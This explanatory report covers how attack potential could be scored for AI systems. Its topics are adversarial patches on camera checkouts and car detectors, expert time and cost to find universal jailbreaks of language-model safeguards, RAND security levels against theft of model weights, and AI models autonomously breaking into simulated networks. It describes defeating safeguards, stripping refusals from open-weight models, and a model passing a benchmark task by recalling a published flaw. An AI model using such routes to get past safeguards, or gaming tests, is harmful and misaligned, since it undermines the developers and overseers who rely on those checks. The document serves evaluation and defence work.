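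Even with a better table, somebody would have to read about an attack and understand it before scoring it. ISO/IEC suggests that researchers could publish the value of each factor along with their attack. This would save laboratories a lot of work, though researchers who want an attack to look important have a reason to score it as easy. Evaluators who skip the difficult papers may also miss attacks they are required to report, since at AVA_VAN.3 they must report vulnerabilities that need Moderate or High attack potential as residual.

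### The factors in deep-learning terms

ISO/IEC wants to restate the five factors in terms that deep-learning researchers already use. The proposal doesn't assign each term to a factor, but the likely pairing is:

| Term | Meaning | Likely factor |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box or white-box access | Whether the attacker sees only the model's answers, or also its weights, design and training data | Knowledge of the TOE |
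| Number of queries | How many inputs the attacker has to try on the model | Window of opportunity |
| Computing time | Hours of work on graphics processors (GPUs) | Elapsed time or equipment |
| Visibility of the change | Whether a person would notice the altered input | Window of opportunity |

The split between black-box and white-box access is the easiest to apply because researchers already describe their attacks this way. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report from the European standards body ETSI, lists gradient-based techniques among those that require full knowledge. An attacker using these techniques calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's answer, which normally requires access to the weights.

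The number of queries an attack needs means little unless evaluators know where the attacker makes them. An attack that needs 2,000 queries would take 200 seconds over the internet at ten queries a second. At a shop's checkout, where each query means holding an object in front of a camera for 20 seconds, it would take 11 hours, and the staff would surely notice.

Computing time poses a similar problem because its score depends on how many GPUs the attacker uses. An attack that needs 200 GPU hours takes more than eight days on one GPU, which scores 2 points for elapsed time in the general table. On 200 rented GPUs, it takes an hour and scores 0, for about the same rent. Evaluators could avoid this by scoring total computing time as equipment.

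A laboratory shouldn't rate a product as more resistant because an attack leaves visible traces, unless someone would see them and intervene. Many researchers try to make their changes to the input imperceptible, which is harder than making a garish patch, but a garish patch is good enough at an unattended checkout.

Ratings may also need to include the attack's success rate, which isn't in ISO/IEC's list of terms. A patch might fool a camera only 30% of the time. If the results are independent, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once, compared with 30% for a single try.

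### A patch that fools a checkout camera

ISO/IEC's example for the middle assurance level is an automated checkout that recognises drinks and other goods by camera. A thief might stick a printed patch on an expensive bottle so that the checkout identifies the bottle as a cheap one. ISO/IEC wants laboratories to concentrate on physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated with real objects, and to spend little time on digital attacks. Digital attacks change the pixels of an image file, which a shopper can't normally reach.

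The new standard's point values are not public, so this trial score uses the general table. Suppose a proficient attacker designs the patch on a freely available model, hoping the checkout's model makes similar mistakes, and gets it working within two weeks and a few visits to the shop.

| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
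| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

The checkout fails at every AVA_VAN level. If the patch worked only when the attacker had the developer's confidential design, the total would be 13 and the checkout would meet AVA_VAN.2. The verdict therefore depends on whether a patch made for one model also fools another, which evaluators can determine only by testing.

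A shop owner may not care much that a laboratory can fool the shop's checkout with an adversarial patch. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a paper on evaluating and defending neural networks, points out that a reasonable attacker will probably prefer a cheaper attack that doesn't touch the AI. For example, a thief can hide a bottle in a coat. The laboratory still has to fail the checkout if it is claimed to resist patches, but an owner deciding where to spend money should compare the different ways to steal a bottle.

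For low-risk products, such as image recognition for personal use, ISO/IEC would exclude attacks that involve training a model to generate an adversarial patch, on the grounds that the attacker knows little about deep learning. This reasoning is less convincing now that a novice can have an AI agent train the model.

### A white-box attack on a vehicle's object detector

ISO/IEC's example for the highest level is the object detection system of a self-driving car. The laboratory should assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the details of any defence. Evaluators should look for methods that have broken the same or a similar defence. They should also adapt promising digital attacks to work on the road, where camera angles, positions and light change.

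The assumption about defences is sensible. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* warns that non-adaptive defences can give a false sense of security, because an attacker who learns how they work can modify the attack to get around them. A black-box test might never reveal this weakness.

It is less clear how full knowledge should affect the score. Suppose an expert needs up to two months and specialised equipment, and owns one of the cars:

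| Factor | Level | Knowledge counted | Knowledge assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two months | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Sensitive, or treated as public | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **17** |
| **Highest level met** | | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.3 |

The white-box attack looks harder in the first column because the attacker has to obtain the developer's documents. In the second column, the evaluators don't count secrecy as a defense. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* cites a recommendation that evaluators take this second approach and assume, as in cryptography, that as little as possible is secret. The second column's lower score is probably the better one for a car on public sale, since an owner can take out the computer and try to copy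 the model, though copying it would add some time and equipment to the attack.

The ISO/SAE 21434 points table gives two months of work 17 points instead of 7, which would raise the totals to 34 and 27. Both totals fall in the very low feasibility range, so a carmaker could easily conclude that nothing needs fixing.

If the finished pattern works on every car with the same model, then once somebody posts it online, a layman needs only a printed copy to repeat the attack. ISO/IEC cites the smartcard table as a precedent but doesn't mention that the table scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it, an approach that would suit printed patches very well.

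### The state of the draft and the other proposals

The project began on 18 September 2025, and ISO/IEC had closed comments on a working draft by 25 February 2026. The remaining stages are a committee draft, an international enquiry and final approval.

Seira Hidano of KDDI Research in Japan, one of the project's editors, was due to report on it at the Common Criteria conference in October 2026. According to the abstract, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), eight national standards bodies support the project, and eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are writing realistic attack scenarios. Hidano also planned to cover threats to large language models and AI agents, which go well beyond the official scope of image recognition. A later project might test the scores on a model product. This could show whether two laboratories give the same patch the same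 points, which would be useful to know before regulators rely on the table.

A points table covers only part of an evaluation. ISO/IEC 26160, registered on 3 February 2026, would add notes on AI to the existing assurance requirements and evaluation steps. ISO/IEC is also considering a new class of security functions for AI, so that developers could state in standard terms what the AI part of a product must do.

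In 2025, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI set up a working group with evaluation laboratories. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the resulting approaches as generic and based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions. ANSSI wants international approval for them. Because they don't target particular uses or evaluation levels, they apply more widely than ISO/IEC 25959, but a laboratory evaluating a checkout would still have to decide which attacks are too difficult to count against the product.

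*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), by Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs, proposes a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. It argues that ordinary penetration testing, aimed at the assets specific to AI, can support a solid evaluation, whereas most current work attacks the model itself. Azouani takes the definitions of those assets from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity that went out for enquiry in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027.

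Evaluators have good reason to test the whole system. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a successful attack on a model doesn't always penetrate the larger system. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) identifies eleven types of attack on AI systems, and misleading a model with altered input is only one of them. Others include code injection and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory. Evaluators can score those with the general table as it stands. But ordinary penetration testing alone would miss the patch on the bottle, because a checkout can misread the bottle even when its model file is perfectly protected.

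### The effort needed to defeat misuse safeguards

Attack potential is harder to apply to language models. A model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons usually has misuse safeguards. Its developer trains it to refuse such requests and may add monitors that block harmful answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers often report how long an expert took to find one, which covers only two of the five factors in an attack potential rating, time and expertise.

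The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Experts defeated one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. A model released six months later took more than 7 hours of expert work and required a new jailbreak. Protection also varied by type of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so more capable models weren't reliably better protected.

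Later results are also mixed. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured the attacker's cost instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A model that withstands the attacks has no attack potential score, because only successful attacks can be scored.

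The general table turns the published times into very low scores, assuming public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer:

| Attacker | Points | Highest AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 10 minutes | 6 | None |
| Expert, 7 hours | 6 | None |
| Layman, up to one month | 4 | None |
| Expert, up to one month | 10 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Expert, more than six months | 25 | AVA_VAN.5 |

A fortyfold increase in expert time adds no points, because any time up to one day scores 0. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours for a similar attack but, more oddly still, the layman's row would give a novice who needed a whole month a lower score than the expert. The lowest score decides the rating. The table suits products that take weeks to break. It would need finer steps at the bottom to show progress in safeguards.

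Evaluators may be wrong to assume unlimited access to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The provider can ban accounts that behave suspiciously, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user may pose a high risk. If an attack used up forty accounts, evaluators could treat them like forty destroyed samples and add 4 points for "moderate" access. The expert's 7-hour jailbreak would then score 10, enough for AVA_VAN.2.

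Automation can lower an attack's score by reducing the expertise it requires. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests and no human specialists. The most effective technique succeeded 11.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. These are success rates for individual requests, so they don't show that a layman can find a universal jailbreak. They do make it harder to justify awarding expertise points for every successful attack.

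Developers report their own figures for effort and success rates. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* describes more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures OpenAI's effort, which makes its findings more credible, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack potential rating depends on the easiest attack that succeeds, not on such averages. Sol withstood FAR.AI's test despite its 59% refusal rate, probably because monitors outside the model blocked much of what it failed to refuse. Evaluators should therefore rate the whole service.

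### Flaws that spread as text

A jailbreak is text, so anyone who receives a copy can paste it in. A published software exploit is equally easy to repeat, so ease of reuse alone doesn't invalidate a score based on effort. But models differ in whether the defender can respond.

The provider of a hosted model can block a jailbreak after it is discovered. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so a published jailbreak may soon stop working, and the attacker then has to find another. If an expert needs 7 hours to find each universal jailbreak and the provider blocks it after three days, keeping access takes a little over two hours of expert work a day. This daily figure describes the protection better than a single total, but it depends on how fast the provider reacts, which no row of the table covers.

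Repairs also complicate certification, because a certificate applies to one identified version of a product. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI notes that users can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors, and that the developer can't patch a jailbreak in copies it no longer hosts. Davies estimates that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even if the first break took more than six months of expert work, which would earn 25 points, repeating it on any copy would take no further effort once the method was published.

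## Security levels for protecting AI model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they encode almost everything the model has learned. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can run the model on other computers without its safeguards. The provider can no longer control that copy, just as nobody can recall an open-weight model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to a grade of attacker that the developer should be able to stop from stealing them. The levels share the abbreviation SL with those for industrial control systems in IEC 62443, but the two scales are separate.

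### What a thief gains

Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, but the resulting weights are stored in a file. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture (how its parts connect), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

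RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, and most users never need to read them. Even so, the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be retrieved.

### Five grades of thief

RAND's "operational capacity" categories put approximate figures on a single operation:

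| Category | Staff | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | RAND security level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure or inside access | 1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | 2 |
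| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (insiders have fewer resources but real access) | 3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state | 4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | 5 |

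The same intelligence service could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the leading nations could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

RAND's scale distinguishes attackers that the Common Criteria put in the same category. The general Common Criteria table gives a year's work by experts from several fields 27 points for time and expertise alone (19 + 8), enough for a "Beyond High" rating. An OC5 operation gets the same 27 points on those two factors, despite having ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget.

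OC3 is problematic because it puts a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang in one category. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A developer at RAND security level 3 therefore needs both sets of measures.

### How RAND turned estimates into lists of measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and compiled 38 methods that could help an attacker reach the weights. With the experts' help, it estimated how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed. The scores range from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each point covering 20 percentage points.

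| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reading secrets from physical signals such as radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Measures against an attack start at the lowest RAND security level where that attack's category scores above 1. Defences against unknown software flaws therefore start at level 2, against bribery at level 3 and against military takeover at level 5. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures in discussion with the experts.

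The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only level 1 protection. They also take into account whether the attackers would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, although the categories describe only resources. For example, an armed break-in might score 1 for a criminal gang because the gang wouldn't dare, even if it could.

The cut-off for adding a measure is based on the chance that a single operation succeeds, but Nevo and colleagues warn that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If ten independent operations each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

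Some of the 2024 scores are probably out of date. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000, which is twice the OC2 budget and a fiftieth of the OC3 budget. Small operations with access to such a model should now be more likely to find unknown flaws than the table suggests. Nevo and colleagues did not include finding unknown flaws among the attacks they thought could change very rapidly.

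It is also unclear whether the amateur with $1,000 has the tools of 2024 or today's. If the amateur has today's tools, stopping an OC1 operation gets harder every year while the list of measures stays the same. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five definitions with the same figures. It also extends the levels to the research techniques behind AI models, which can leak in a conversation. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

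### Limiting how much data can leave

Large files take time to steal, so a developer can protect weights by restricting how much data leaves the place where it keeps them. RAND's measures become stricter in roughly this way:

| RAND security level | Where the developer keeps the weights | Limit on data leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly with an ordinary cloud provider, encrypted | None |
| 2 | Only on servers, with stronger encryption | None, but the developer blocks or searches for unauthorised copies |
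| 3 | In a few centrally managed places | Staff must use a restricted interface, and one option caps output at, for example, 1% of the weights' size a year |
| 4 | In physically separate setups | Hardware caps output over all connections at, for example, 5% of the weights' size a year |
| 5 | On a completely isolated network, or inside tamperproof hardware that cannot output them | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, with several people approving each transfer |

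For level 3, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. If the weights take up one terabyte at 16 bits per weight, a single researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to smuggle them out. But RAND notes that a model still works decently at 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the file to 250 gigabytes and the time to about 21 years. If an attacker controlled 50 accounts, the number RAND gives as a possible maximum, the theft would take five months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker could take over their accounts by infecting their computers.

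RAND's example figures don't fit together well. Fifty quotas total 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of this model rather than 1%. The level 5 limit is also 600 gigabytes a year, while the level 4 limit of 5% of the model is only 50 gigabytes. The levels are cumulative, so the stricter level 4 limit would presumably still apply at level 5. RAND says that setting the level 4 threshold accurately needs more research, and developers should treat the other figures just as cautiously.

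The experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their value probably depends on how the model is used. If a million customers each receive six kilobytes of text a day, about a thousand words, they reach the 50-gigabyte limit in just over eight days. A research team that mostly needs charts and test scores could work within the same limit for much longer.

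### What "likely to thwart" claims

RAND defines levels 1 to 4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the matching operations. The definition of level 5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its matching operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, notes that RAND could have given "likely" a probability. The number would matter a lot, since even a level 4 system that stopped each OC4 operation with 90% probability would have a 65% chance of letting at least one of ten independent operations through.

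The claim also differs in its evidence from an AVA_VAN result, which comes from a laboratory's own attacks on the product. RAND lists measures that experts consider the minimum for each level, and says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It provides no table for scoring a developer's actual defences and no certification body. In this respect the RAND levels resemble the checklists of IEC 62443.

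The lists do include tests of the developer's defences. Level 2 requires a review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation. At level 3, an elite outside team tests the system with access to its design, its code and an employee's credentials. At level 4, the developer also places software next to the weights that continually tries to copy itself to the internet. These tests can reveal serious weaknesses, but RAND gives no rule for converting their results into a level.

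Level 3 requires two independent layers of defence, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails, even if the others would have stopped the thief. This rule is meant to leave a margin for undiscovered attacks.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to meet level 4 or 5 therefore depends more on which experts the developer trusts than a claim to meet level 1 or 2 does.

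### Two uses of the word "capability"

RAND defines its security levels by the capability of the thief trying to steal the weights. In AI developers' safety policies, "capability" usually refers to what the model can do, which determines the security level the developer should choose.

Suppose a company has one model that summarises documents and another that can find and exploit unknown flaws in banking software. RAND security level 3 means protection against the same attackers for both models. But the company might choose level 2 for the first and level 4 for the second, because theft of the second would do far more harm.

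Most developers set capability thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer tests it further or adds safeguards. In February 2026, the cyber thresholds included:

| Developer | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
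| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help |

The thresholds in this table don't clearly correspond to RAND levels. They mostly concern help for people with little skill, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers rarely discuss how well-resourced attackers would use their models. Yet levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop those attackers. An intelligence service with a thousand specialists may gain little from a model whose main danger is that it helps novices.

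There are still good reasons to guard a dangerous model against more capable thieves. A more useful model is worth a more expensive operation, and a stolen copy may spread from the first thief to less careful ones. Both reasons involve a judgment about who would want the model and what they would do with it, so choosing a target level still requires considering motivation and consequences, as it does with the industrial levels.

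RAND leaves that choice open. Nevo and colleagues list three relevant considerations: the model's capabilities, whether these could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere.

### What developers have committed to

Anthropic used to have a firm commitment to tie its security to its models' capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under this commitment, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required measures in place before reaching the next capability level.

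Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. The company now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind and safety would suffer. GovAI cites a RAND security level as one measure affected by this change. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy names RAND security level 4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

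Anthropic continues to apply its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) measures to its models, and its security must now cover threats from insiders. ASL is Anthropic's own scale, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's security level 3, though RAND's scale also starts to cover insiders at that level.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is partly right. If several companies guard equally dangerous models badly, one company's excellent security prevents less harm, because thieves can steal from the others. But bad security elsewhere doesn't make Anthropic's weights any harder to steal. Every developer could also use the same argument to justify waiting, and the strongest protections take years to build.

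*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes another developer whose policy requires security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for each of its misuse thresholds, and criticises this wording as vague. The level itself is a bigger concern, because RAND does not count insiders among the threats at SL 2 and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system protected at that level.

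Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets rules for external review of the company's risk reports, covering the choice of reviewers, their access and what the review should contain. According to thezvi, Anthropic promised in version 3 only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Reviewers can judge whether a report's evidence supports its conclusions, but such a review is not equivalent to an AVA_VAN evaluation, in which evaluators would try to take the weights.

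### Work on the highest level

In 2024, RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible". It expected that some of the necessary measures could take about five years to develop and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo, who co-wrote the report, has since called for a national effort to reach that level, warning that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

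The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical roadmap and a standard for level 5. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. A standard could define what counts as meeting the level, which RAND deliberately left open in its lists.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that run models behind strict internal partitions and data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. RAND considers the design feasible with proven technology, but the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would rule out many ordinary uses. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

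A company that sells a model to millions of people and updates it every few weeks could hardly work this way. For production models, the 2024 report recommended developing hardware that holds the weights and answers requests but has no function for reading them out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say companies that expect to need level 4 or 5 should start planning buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks now, even if completion is years away. These companies therefore have to choose a level before they know how capable their models will be.

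## Measuring an AI system's own capability as an attacker

RAND grades thieves by their staff, time and money, but if an AI model could attack on its own, evaluators would have to grade the model's own capability.

Common Criteria scores rate attacks, but they can also be used to grade an attacker. Someone who can carry out a 15-point attack has at least Moderate attack potential. Evaluators could test a model on attacks with known scores and record the highest-scoring one it completes. The scores are hard to apply to a model because the five factors behind them describe what a human attacker needs, and each means something different for a model.

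### The five factors applied to a model

A model's working time depends on how much computing someone pays for. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break in, at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Those times score 0 and 1 point respectively in the general Common Criteria table. As with the attack on HAWK, the cost is more informative than the time. The $1 million budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate would pay for almost 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

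A model's expertise varies across attack skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports average success rates of 100% for simulated network attacks, 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% for evading detection. The weak evasion score matters when the target is a monitored network but not when it is a product in the attacker's possession, so a single expertise grade would be wrong for one of these targets.

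Knowledge and access depend on where the model is deployed. A coding agent inside a software company can read source code that would add 7 points to an outsider's attack, and it may already have an account on the network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the model gets the source code of software like that in OpenAI's internal systems. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Withholding the code may not help much, since Astra solved 99.2% of reverse-engineering challenges in another test without source code, with four attempts at each.

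Equipment adds almost nothing to the rating when the attacker is an AI system. A restricted model can add 7 points as bespoke equipment when a human uses it, but not when the model is itself the attacker, because it doesn't need to be granted access. On Zero Energy, the models also built or repaired their own tools.

A model's grade is valid only for a stated deployment and computing budget, much as a product's certificate is valid only for the environment the evaluation assumed.

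### Exercises, simulated networks and task length

Capture-the-flag exercises are the simplest measure in use. Because they mostly test separate skills, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker. The paper estimates what a model could do alone by testing it on whole attacks, from reconnaissance onwards.

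A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to complete such an attack. AISI's first two ranges required a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and both had a weak path built in. The Zero Energy range has no built-in path. The models received only the goal of recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the research department's network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

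The conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, a misconfigured router gave them better access than intended, and no human defenders responded. A real company would have more users, cloud services and old equipment, which could make an attack harder or easier.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks every time. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

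Task length is the measure closest to attack potential, because both depend on human working time. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. An attack of that length using public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer scores 6 points, or 7 if the work is spread over more than a day. Both scores are in the Basic range, so a model could complete every task in the suite without showing more than Basic attack potential. If only time and expertise added points, a model would have to do work that takes an expert more than two weeks to show Enhanced-Basic potential, and more than four months to show High potential.

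Hardly any tests of that length exist. In March 2026, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* suggested that AI systems able to automate months-long campaigns could be only a few years away. By September, GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. This would probably have taken human experts far more than 12 hours, but nobody can convert it into points without an estimate of how long they would have needed.

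### Turning success rates into a level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a way to reduce many results to one level. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate for each group and choose a threshold, such as 10%. The model's level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below that threshold.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, shows how much the threshold matters:

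| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 10%, both models reach "Hard", although Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol only 34. At 20%, Astra still reaches "Hard" and Sol reaches no level. At 35%, Astra passes "Easy" and "Hard" but fails "Medium". The method assumes that success falls as tasks get harder, so the predicted difficulty evidently doesn't match how difficult the tasks are for these models.

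The upper limit is also uncertain because there were only seven Elite challenges. If the results were independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving each would fail all seven 48% of the time.

OpenAI defines its highest level in words rather than as a percentage. A model is "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. The definition describes a real threat more directly than a percentage does, but "many" and "hardened" leave as much to judgment as "moderate resources" does in IEC 62443.

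### How quickly tests stop being useful

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. This now happens within weeks:

| Test | Still useful | Saturated | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises | 15 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 51 days |
| ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known browser flaws | 23 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 40 days |
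| Zero Energy | First used in late 2026 | Solved on first use | None |

In February, Liu and colleagues reported a "distinct capability ceiling" on CyBench, where models consistently failed tasks that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not the stronger Opus 4.5, so part of that ceiling was due to their choice of models. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every CyBench task, according to Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). In July, the British and American governments still found ExploitBench informative enough to use in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy, which took five months to build, "to hold for a lot longer".

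A model may earn a perfect score partly by remembering published flaws. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Even on this version, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

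Developers can also train specifically for the tests. The Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise.

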